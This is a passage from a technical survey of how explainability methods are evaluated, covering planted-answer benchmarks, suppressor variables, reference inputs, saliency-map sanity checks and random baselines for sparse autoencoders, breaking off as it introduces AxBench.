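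A faithful explanation of this network would mark only the shape near the edge and would lose points for omitting the centre. Training on two images is an extreme case, since a single difference between them is enough to label both correctly. But larger datasets have the same problem whenever more than one rule gives the right labels, because high accuracy does not show which rule the network learned.

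Faber and colleagues raised this objection about graph networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). These networks make predictions about things joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. In a standard benchmark, researchers add "houses" to a graph, each a square with a triangle on top, and the planted answer is the whole house. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that, for several types of node, the square or the triangle alone led to the right prediction nearly as often as the house did. A house has six links, three of them in the triangle. If a network relies only on the triangle, a faithful explanation marks three of the six links and scores 0.5 for overlap with the planted answer, while an unfaithful one that marks the whole house scores 1.

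*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified, and these pitfalls imply conditions for a valid benchmark. Only one explanation should lead to the right label. The trained network should also predict well, because a weak one may rely on something unrelated to the planted rule. If a benchmark meets both conditions, the network very likely uses the rule. The planted answer must also be hard to find by chance, but in some existing benchmarks a random node or link is enough to recover it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* instead proposes searching for the most compact pattern that suffices for the particular trained network and using that as the reference.

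### Networks built by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid the problem by setting the weights of small neural networks themselves. Each network has one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. To find the correct credit for a feature, they usually set the feature to zero and record how far the output falls. If a network computes 2*a* + 3*b* and the input is *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the output is 11 and the correct credits are 8 for *a* and 3 for *b*. An explanation's score is its average squared difference from the correct credits, so lower is better.

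The researchers tested several methods. Input × gradient multiplies each feature's value by the output's sensitivity to it. Integrated Gradients adds up these sensitivities along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one, and DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network for the same two inputs. Shapley value sampling adds features in many orders and averages each feature's effect on the output. KernelSHAP and LIME fit a linear model to the network's outputs for altered inputs.

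| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature sets another's weight | "And" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |

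DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were perfect on three of these tests, but Shapley value sampling was clearly better when one feature cancelled another. Lee and colleagues think the gradient methods failed there because the cancellation pushes gradients inside the network to zero, so neither feature gets any credit. They do not claim to rank the methods definitively.

Even when researchers know every weight in a network, they still have to choose how to divide the credit among its inputs. Suppose a switch sets the weight of a feature *x* to 1 when it is off and 3 when it is on. If *x* = 2 and the switch is on, the output is 6. XAI-Units sets *x* to zero first, which removes all 6 points and leaves no credit for the switch. A Shapley value averages this result with the one from turning the switch off first, which gives 4 points to *x* and 2 to the switch. The benchmark counts this as an error,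 although it is reasonable to give the switch some credit for tripling the weight of *x*.

The tests are less ambiguous when a feature has no effect. In one such test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular library of explanation methods, had an average error of 62.9 on this test. When Lee and colleagues applied DeepLIFT as its inventors had recommended, the error was zero. With a trained model and real data, it would have been hard to tell whether the error came from the method, the software or the model.

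Lee and colleagues also trained networks to classify shapes on textured backgrounds, and treated the shape as the correct explanation. For a convolutional network, Integrated Gradients assigned 95% of the importance to the shape when every shape appeared equally often on every background. This fell to 53% when some shapes appeared mostly on particular backgrounds. The network had probably learned to use the background, in which case the explanation scored lower because it reflected this.

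AttributionLab, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses larger hand-built networks that process images. In its main task, the network names the commonest colour among several patches. It recognises colours with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a whole number *x*, the expression

ReLU(ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1))

is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 if not. Subtracting its value for *i* = 5 from its value for *i* = 4 therefore gives 1 only when *x* is exactly 5. Computers store a colour as three whole numbers, so three such detectors can recognise it. Later layers count the pixels of each colour. Every pixel of the winning colour counts for the answer, every pixel of another patch colour counts equally against it, and the background counts for nothing.

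The score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a map's importance that falls on pixels that matter, and recall is how fully the map covers those pixels. The table ranks eight methods on this task and eight on a simpler one, in which the network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30.

| Method | Rank for white pixels | Rank for commonest colour |
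|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 | not ranked |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 8 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 7 | 4 |
| Information bottleneck | 8 | 2 |
| LIME | not ranked | 1 |

The top three methods for white pixels were all close to perfect, and all eight beat a map of random values and a uniform map. The information bottleneck method, which limits the information passing through one of the network's layers, moved from last to second on the colour task. One reason is that the colour ranking uses only the pixels that favour the winning colour. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often got wrong whether they counted for or against the answer, so it would have done better if the ranking had ignored the direction of the effect.

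Both teams acknowledge that hand-built networks may not behave like trained ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't treat passing their benchmark as conclusive evidence that a method works. Failing it is still informative, because failure on one hand-built network is enough to refute a claim that the method works on any network of that type.

### Credit for a feature that says nothing about the answer

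Researchers also disagree about which features a correct explanation should include. Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1, and a model receives two measurements, *x*₁ = *y* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, where *d* is a disturbance that has nothing to do with *y*. The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always right because the disturbance cancels. In this version, *d* is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2:

| *y* | *d* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
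|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Predicting the label from *x*₂ alone is no better than guessing, because each value of *x*₂ occurs once with each label. Predictions from *x*₁ alone can be right 67% of the time, and predictions from both can always be right. Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor, a variable that improves predictions by removing noise from another variable.

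An explanation should credit *x*₂ if the reference is "features the model uses", but not if it is "features associated with the label". XAI-Units takes the model's features as its reference, and its rule for a weighted sum gives +3 to *x*₁ and −2 to *x*₂ when *y* = +1 and *d* = 2. The six methods whose XAI-Units scores appear above all had zero error on weighted sums, so they would also give −2 to *x*₂, which is wrong if the reference is "features associated with the label".

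In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed a slightly more general version of this problem and showed that gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give the suppressor some importance. In some versions of the problem, the best model's weight on the suppressor is more than twice its weight on the informative feature. This is partly due to the units of measurement, since a feature with a small range needs a large weight to have any effect.

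A few methods give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the example, the output equals *y*, so its covariance is 1 with *x*₁ and 0 with *x*₂. Pattern works because it uses the statistics of the data as well as the model.

Wilming and other colleagues had already tested explanation methods on generated data in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), and many popular methods performed poorly. Later benchmarks, summarized in *EXACT* (2024), use images with a T shape near one corner or an L shape near the opposite corner. Some versions have smoothed background noise, which makes pixels outside the shape correlate with pixels inside it. The outside pixels then act as suppressors, and explanation methods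 tended to highlight them.

Faithfulness tests that remove features do not count this as a mistake. If an evaluator sets *x*₂ to zero, the model's output becomes *x*₁, and its accuracy in the example falls from 100% to 67%. An explanation therefore scores better on the test if it credits *x*₂.

### Which reference fits which purpose

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that for most uses of explanations, a minimum requirement is that the features marked as important are associated with the label. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure normally varies with age, a good model may use age to correct for that. A doctor who sees age marked as important could wrongly conclude that the disease depends on age, or distrust a model that is working well. A researcher looking for causes of the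 disease could waste time studying age.

They also question whether the model "uses" *x*₂ in any meaningful sense, since its output is statistically independent of *x*₂. The answer depends on which change one considers. If the disturbance changes, both measurements change together and the output stays the same, but if someone changes only the number entered for *x*₂, the output changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The first reference suits people who want to learn about the world, and the second suits those who want to know how the program responds to its inputs.

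A developer who drops *x*₂ because an explanation omits it would make a perfect model wrong a third of the time. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. They also discuss a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The weight does not prove that the model discriminates, because the model may be using sex to remove a bias from another measurement. But an explanation that left sex out would mislead a regulator who must check whether the model uses it at all.

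Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use loans to argue for the second reference. A rejected applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so they argue that the explanation should credit only the features the bank's model uses. On data from a lending site, they compared interventional Shapley values, which break the correlations between features, with observational ones, which keep them. Setting the features ranked highest by the interventional values to their averages lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than doing the same with the observational ranking.

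This result was almost guaranteed because the model was linear on the scale the researchers used. In such a model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from its average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature moves to its average. The test illustrates what the interventional version measures, but it is not independent evidence that applicants should prefer it.

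For biology, Chen and colleagues recommend the observational version. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The observational version recovered more of the 40 genes because it shares credit among correlated genes, including ones the model didn't use. A researcher choosing genes for further experiments would want those genes as candidates.

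Neither version solves the suppressor problem. When *y* = +1 and *d* = 0, the observational version splits the credit equally between *x*₁ and *x*₂, because *x*₂ resolves the uncertainty that remains once *x*₁ is known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes continuing disagreement over the two versions and recommends that authors state which one they compute.

Checking each feature's association with the label can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. A reference that checked features one at a time would call both unimportant. Martin and Haufe (2026) concede in *cc-Shapley* that, for this reason, checking single features is not enough.

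Their alternative uses knowledge of what causes what. In their example, a blood glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in a patient who has eaten nothing (85 + 40), but not in one who ate 100 units of carbohydrate (85 + 0.4 × 100). Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes. The causal version gives breakfast no credit, and it would still credit both features in the product example. But it requires a causal diagram of the data, and researchers often do not have one. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea behind Pattern to more complex models to reduce the credit that suppressors receive.

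### How the reference input changes the scores

Even when researchers agree on the model and the purpose, the correct credits depend on the reference input. Suppose a model adds 2 points to a risk score for each degree of body temperature, and a patient's temperature is 39°C. The temperature contributes 78 points compared with 0°C, 4 points compared with a normal 37°C, and −2 points compared with 40°C.

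Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their correct answers depend on the choice of baseline. They generally use zero because people tend to consider it neutral, but it does not suit the tests on one group of networks, where a value of zero is informative, as a heart rate of zero would be. They write that a good explanation should give a feature with that value some credit, but under their formula its correct credit is zero, because replacing zero with zero changes nothing.

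A small change in the reference input can decide whether a method passes. The images in AttributionLab have a very dark grey background (colour values 20, 20, 20). Integrated Gradients failed the test with the usual black reference (0, 0, 0) but passed with the dark grey. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output, also needed the right reference. Zhang and colleagues knew the right one because they had designed the network to ignore it, but nobody knows it for a trained network.

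Evaluators face a similar choice when they test faithfulness by removing pixels, because they have to replace those pixels with something. *Back to the Baseline* studies this fill-in value, which is part of the scoring test, not the explanation method. It applied more than 15 explanation methods to an image classifier and scored them by deletion, which replaces the most important pixels first and records how fast the classifier's score falls. The fill-in values included black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill-in value.

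The paper also proves that, even for a linear model, the best method can depend on whether features are replaced with zero or have noise added. In an invented example, a model computes 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. Replacing each feature with zero changes the output by 3 for *a* and by 5 for *b*, so *b* appears more important. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the output three times as much through *a*, so *a* appears more important. Replacing features with zero therefore favours methods that multiply weights by values, such as Integrated Gradients, while adding noise favours methods that use the weights alone.

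Insertion works in the other direction, starting from a blank image and adding the most important pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but *Back to the Baseline* questions whether they can be trusted, because about 80% of the insertion score comes from images that look very different from anything the classifier saw in training. Fill-in values that removed more information also tended to produce images less like the training data. The paper proposes making a fill-in image for each classifier, designed to activate none of the features in its second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off but does not remove it.

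AttributionLab lets researchers check these tests against a known answer. Zhang and colleagues gave their colour network extra units that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. With these units active, the ranking of methods by insertion had a correlation of 0.02 with the ranking by the planted answer, and the ranking by deletion had one of 0.47. Without them, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.61. The paper's table of ranks implies lower figures with the units active, −0.36 for insertion and −0.19 for deletion, so the paper probably contains an error. Under either set of figures, insertion did not indicate which methods were right when the units were active.

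### Evaluation without a correct answer

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose evaluating explanations without planted answers or removal tests. They object that some benchmarks use a linear model's weights as the correct explanation for every case. Many of the usual measures then compare only the order or the signs of the scores. An explanation would therefore get the same score for a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 as for one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature hardly matters in the first model and matters almost as much as the first feature in the second model. This criticism does not apply to the credits in XAI-Units, which change with the model and the case.

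Rawal and colleagues' method, AXE, takes the few features that an explanation ranks highest and tries to predict the model's answer from those features alone, using the other cases in the dataset. The explanation scores well if the prediction matches the model's answer. The evaluator therefore needs no correct explanation and no artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues base the idea on user research suggesting that explanations are useful when they help people predict what a model will do.

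Rawal and colleagues mainly demonstrate AXE on fairwashing, in which someone produces an explanation that hides a model's use of a protected attribute such as race. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they test the model on artificial inputs, where a dishonest designer can make it behave differently. The researchers report that AXE detected a leading attack of this kind, which is good evidence that its score reflects the model's behaviour on real cases. The result is less informative about ordinary models, because nobody knows the right ranking of explanations for them.

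AXE replaces the correct answer with the assumption that the most important features are the ones that best predict the model's output. In the suppressor example, if an explanation may name only one feature, AXE would score *x*₁, which predicts the output 67% of the time, higher than *x*₂, which does no better than chance. If the explanation may name two, it needs *x*₂ for a perfect score. When the label is the product of two features, neither is predictive alone, so a test of the top feature could not distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

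The assumption also fails to distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is only correlated with it. If a lender's model uses postcodes, and almost everyone in each postcode is of the same race, an explanation based on race could score as well as one based on postcode. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether decisions differ by race, but one who needs to know which of the two the model takes as an input would have to change one while keeping the other fixed, or look inside the model.

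## Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders compared with random ones

When nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained model, researchers can still test an explanation tool against a random baseline. They can randomize the model and check whether its explanation changes, or randomize part of the tool and check whether the tool's scores fall.

### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmap methods by randomizing image classifiers, because they were concerned that a heatmap can look convincing while containing no information about the classifier. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produced pictures very similar to some popular heatmaps, although it uses no classifier or training data. A person who sees a bird's outline in a heatmap may therefore conclude that the classifier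 recognised the bird by its outline, even though an edge detector would show the same outline.

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and compares the heatmaps from before and after. The main version randomises the weights in stages from the output layer to the input, which took 17 steps for the network Inception v3. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them. This network memorised its training images but could only guess on new ones. If a heatmap stays the same after either change, it cannot be showing what the network learned from the real labels.

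| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient (how sensitive the output is to each pixel) | Passed |
| GradCAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation (the gradient with negative values removed at each layer) | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM (GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients and input × gradient | Mixed |

The mixed results arise because the last two methods multiply by the pixel's value, so a black pixel with a value of zero gets no importance whatever the network's weights are. A handwritten digit on a black background therefore stays visible in the heatmap of a random network. The signs of the scores did change, but this is invisible in a heatmap that shows only the size of each score. If the trained network gives three pixels scores of +5, −4 and +1, and the randomized network gives them −5, +4 and +1, the two heatmaps look the same even though two of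 the scores have changed sign.

An explanation passes this test by differing from the baseline, whereas it has to outscore a placebo given to people. A map fails if it looks the same once the network has lost everything it learned, and such a map is no use to a developer who wants to find faults in the network. Passing proves much less, since a map can change for reasons unrelated to the network.

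### Criticism of the randomization test

Other researchers later ranked methods by the amount of change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise does extremely well in such a ranking, because a random map is different every time and its similarity to the previous one is close to zero. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which may help explain their good results. Binder and colleagues also blurred the parts of the image that each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation did better on this test than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Removal tests like this one have their own problems, but it is hard to dismiss a method just because it ranks near the bottom on change when it ranks near the top on removal.

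Their second objection is that randomizing a network from the top leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the upper layers can make the network respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues derived a formula for how often random weights reverse the order of importance. If one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive output is at most about 6%.

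Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, randomizing one layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the originals. When a network has barely changed, a faithful explanation of it should barely change either, so a method could improve its score in this case by becoming less faithful. Binder and colleagues accept the principle of the 2018 test but recommend using it only as a pass-or-fail check.

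Whether a method fails the test can depend on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. If a picture has only one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their heatmaps will look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text. They also confirmed that multiplying by the input adds the input's patterns to the map regardless of the model's weights.

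The 2018 result therefore still shows that a heatmap's visual appeal is poor evidence that it explains the model, but it is a weaker reason to reject guided backpropagation for every task.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A heatmap explains one answer by highlighting parts of the input. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to split the activity inside a model into parts that each correspond to one concept. The method is based on the hypothesis that language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, with each concept having its own direction in the space of possible activity.

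Let *x* be the list of numbers that describes a layer's activity at one word. The autoencoder has two halves:

encoder: *z* = *f*(*W*·*x* + *b*)

decoder: *x̂* = *c* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

The encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *z*, whose entries are called latents. The function *f* sets most of them to zero. The decoder gives each latent a direction *d* and adds up the directions of the active latents to produce *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping few latents active. Researchers then label each latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

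An autoencoder can approximate a model's activity closely and still find the wrong parts. For example, a hypothetical activity of (3, 2) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), but it also equals 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1). Both versions are exact and use two directions. If the model built its activity from the first pair, an autoencoder that found the second would reconstruct the activity perfectly but explain it wrongly. With many examples, requiring the autoencoder to use few latents narrows the possibilities, but it does not always leave only one.

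### Freezing parts of the autoencoder at random

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions that kept some of their random starting values fixed during training. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The layer's activity at each word is a list of 2,304 numbers, which the autoencoders turned into 73,728 latents. In the comparison below, about 160 latents were active at a time.

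| Baseline | What it cannot learn | What it still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction of each latent | Which activity switches each latent on |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Any direction more than about 37° from its random start (a cosine similarity below 0.8) | Which activity switches each latent on, and small changes of direction |
| Frozen encoder | Which pattern of activity each latent responds to | The threshold for switching on, and the direction of each latent |

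If full training finds real features of the model, it should clearly beat all three baselines. The abstract reports that the baselines nearly matched full training, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

The interpretability test used two models. A language model wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it most, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the latent. Half of those texts did, so guessing would score 0.50.

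Sparse probing takes a concept, such as a person's profession, and finds the latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without that concept. The score is how accurately this one latent identifies the concept in other texts. Guessing would again score 0.50.

Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes the intended fact. An experimenter might replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5.

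The three figures in the abstract do not all come from the same baseline. The following scores are for one design, called BatchTopK:

| Measure | Guessing or doing nothing | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | about 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

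Explained variance is the share of variation in the model's activity that the autoencoder reproduces. The frozen decoder produced the 0.69 for probing but did poorly at causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder produced the 0.73 for editing but scored only 0.66 for probing. Taking the best baseline for each measure favours the baselines, as it does in Qiu's comparison of heatmaps with displaced boxes.

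The comparison also depends on the lowest possible score, which for editing is the 0.50 that doing nothing would get. Full training gained 0.22 over that, and the frozen decoder, at 0.55, gained about 0.05, or a quarter as much. The raw scores make the gap look smaller, since 0.55 is about three quarters of the fully trained score. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, where fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 for editing. The frozen versions scored close to that, but doing nothing would too, so these results are little evidence that they work as well as fully trained ones.

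### What the frozen versions still learn

The researchers trained the remaining parts of each of the three baselines on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so none of the baselines is a fully random autoencoder. If one of them matches a fully trained autoencoder, that doesn't show that a fully random one would.

The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. The baselines with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still train the encoder. Their good scores show that an autoencoder can do well on these measures without learning good directions, but not that it can do well without learning anything. The frozen-encoder baseline is a better test of whether learning is needed, and it did clearly worse than full training. Its probing score was significantly lower, by 0.08 (p < 0.01), and only about 30% of its latents scored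 above 0.7 for interpretability, while the average for full training was 0.90.

Still, 0.64 for probing is surprisingly good for latents that respond to random patterns. Their gain over guessing is about 60% of the gain from full training. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents some will match a concept by chance. A probing score of 0.64 is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a feature, even though it is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

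The soft-frozen decoder can still change substantially during training. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so every latent can turn a long way towards something it has learned. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any latent reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature is practically zero, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to edit a fact.

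They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a new direction, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These are small losses for such a tight limit. This supports their suspicion that the scores come mostly from the encoder's choice of which nearly random directions to combine.

Statistical tests support a weaker conclusion than the abstract does. Across two designs, three model layers and five frozen variants, full training did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Some variants used poorly chosen starting values and were easy to beat. But each comparison had only three training runs per version, so many non-significant results could hide a real advantage for full training. The soft-frozen decoder was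 never significantly worse at editing, which is the best support for the claim that a baseline matched full training.

### Searching for 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activity, where they knew the correct features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each example was a sum of about 20 of them in varying amounts. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and the right average number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a similarity above 0.8 with it.

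When all 3,200 features were equally common, the two designs in the main comparison each recovered 3 of them, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic setting, where a few features were common and most were rare, three of four designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered more.

The designs explained a high share of the variance while recovering few features because they found almost only the most common ones. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 9% of features produce about 60% of all the activity, so an autoencoder can reproduce most of the activity by learning those features and approximating the rest. This is a serious weakness for someone looking for a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a model is being deceptive, and explained variance would not reveal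 it.

The autoencoders recovered 9% of the features, which is a failure compared with the complete list. But a dictionary of random directions would almost certainly recover none, since the chance of even one match above 0.8 is less than one in a trillion. The autoencoders therefore learned something about the artificial data, though far less than their users would want.

The researchers argue that real activity would be harder still, because the artificial features occur independently and real ones do not. But the artificial data are harder in one respect, because their features are more crowded and so harder to separate. They have one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while the autoencoders for Gemma used one active latent for every 14. A second artificial benchmark, SynthSAEBench, includes related features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and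 its best match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs.

### Weak measures or weak autoencoders

The frozen baselines' results could mean that the usual measures are too weak to detect good features, or that the autoencoders have learned few good features. The first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* leaned towards the second interpretation, concluding that current autoencoders do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised abstract concludes only that the measures cannot establish that features are meaningful. In the current version, Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders.

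The revised conclusion fits the evidence better. If a partly random autoencoder and a fully trained one get the same score, that score is not evidence of what full training added. The trained one may still have better features that the measure misses. This may be true of TopK, which recovered more of the known features in the artificial data than its rivals did. On Gemma, its frozen versions were still competitive with full training, as were those of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage exists only in the artificial data. If it also exists in Gemma, the usual measures missed it.

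Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of sparse autoencoder benchmarks. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder to find how far apart two single scores must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Difference in Korznikov and colleagues' abstract |
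|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.016 | 0.03 in favour of full training |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.035 | 0.03 in favour of full training |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | 0.01 in favour of the baseline |

By this standard, full training probably has a small real advantage in interpretability, while the probing result is uncertain. The editing threshold is too lenient for this purpose, because it covers only the noise from repeating an evaluation and not the additional noise from retraining the autoencoder. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, editing scores for Gemma's layer 12 varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, so a lead of 0.01 is well within that variation.

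Chanin also found that two measures in the collection fell during training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Both test whether switching off latents removes one concept from a classifier, and Chanin advises against using either. Korznikov and colleagues used neither, but they did use sparse probing, which can rank similar autoencoders inconsistently. When Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, a different variant scored best on single-latent probing each time.

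These tests support the view that the measures are weak, although telling four similar variants apart is harder than telling a trained encoder from a random one. The most reliable measure Chanin tested was a version of probing that used 113 datasets instead of 5. Korznikov and colleagues used five kinds of concept, so repeating their comparison with the larger set would be an obvious improvement.

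Another experiment applied the idea of Adebayo and colleagues to autoencoders by randomizing the language model instead of the autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders trained on random language models often had interpretability scores similar to those trained on real ones. A random model has learned no concepts, but its activity still depends on the text it receives, so a latent can respond to one word. Such a latent is easy to describe whether or not the model uses that word. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, interpretability researchers consider the result valid but partly due to the automatic method of describing latents. This again suggests a problem with the measure, but the result also means that a clear description of a latent doesn't prove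 that the model uses the concept.

Random baselines can also provide evidence against the autoencoders. If two training runs find the model's real features, they should find the same directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the agreement between runs with the agreement expected from random dictionaries. With limited computing power, agreement was still within 1.5% of the random level when the autoencoders' reconstructions seemed to have stopped improving, so a researcher who judged them by their reconstructions would have stopped training before they found anything reproducible.

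In at least one application, trained autoencoders clearly outperformed random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match corresponding items, including terms in different languages and statements in formal mathematics. The control was a random encoder with the same number of latents, the same sparsity and the same extra weight for rare latents. The researchers decided in advance to keep their claim only if the trained autoencoder did better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. It did better in 16 of the 17 they ran and tied in the other.

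The score was the average of one divided by the rank of the correct match, so first place counted as 1 and second place as 0.5. The trained autoencoder led by 0.10 to 0.55 on formal mathematics. The random encoder did worse than using the model's activity directly. So for this task, neither the large number of latents nor the weighting explains the result, and training must have contributed. However, success at matching does not show that each latent stands for one concept, since many latents together can identify an item even if none is understandable alone.

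### Prompts, probes and neurons as baselines

Beating a random autoencoder is only weak evidence that a trained one is worth choosing as a tool. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. The tests used two sizes of Gemma, with 500 concepts for each layer studied.

One of the simplest methods is the difference in means. It takes a set of texts that contain the concept and a set that do not, and subtracts their average activity:

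direction = average activity with the concept − average activity without it

A researcher detects the concept by measuring how far new activity points in this direction, and steers the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activity. The other methods compared included linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the model's activity), further training of the model, and asking for the concept in the prompt.

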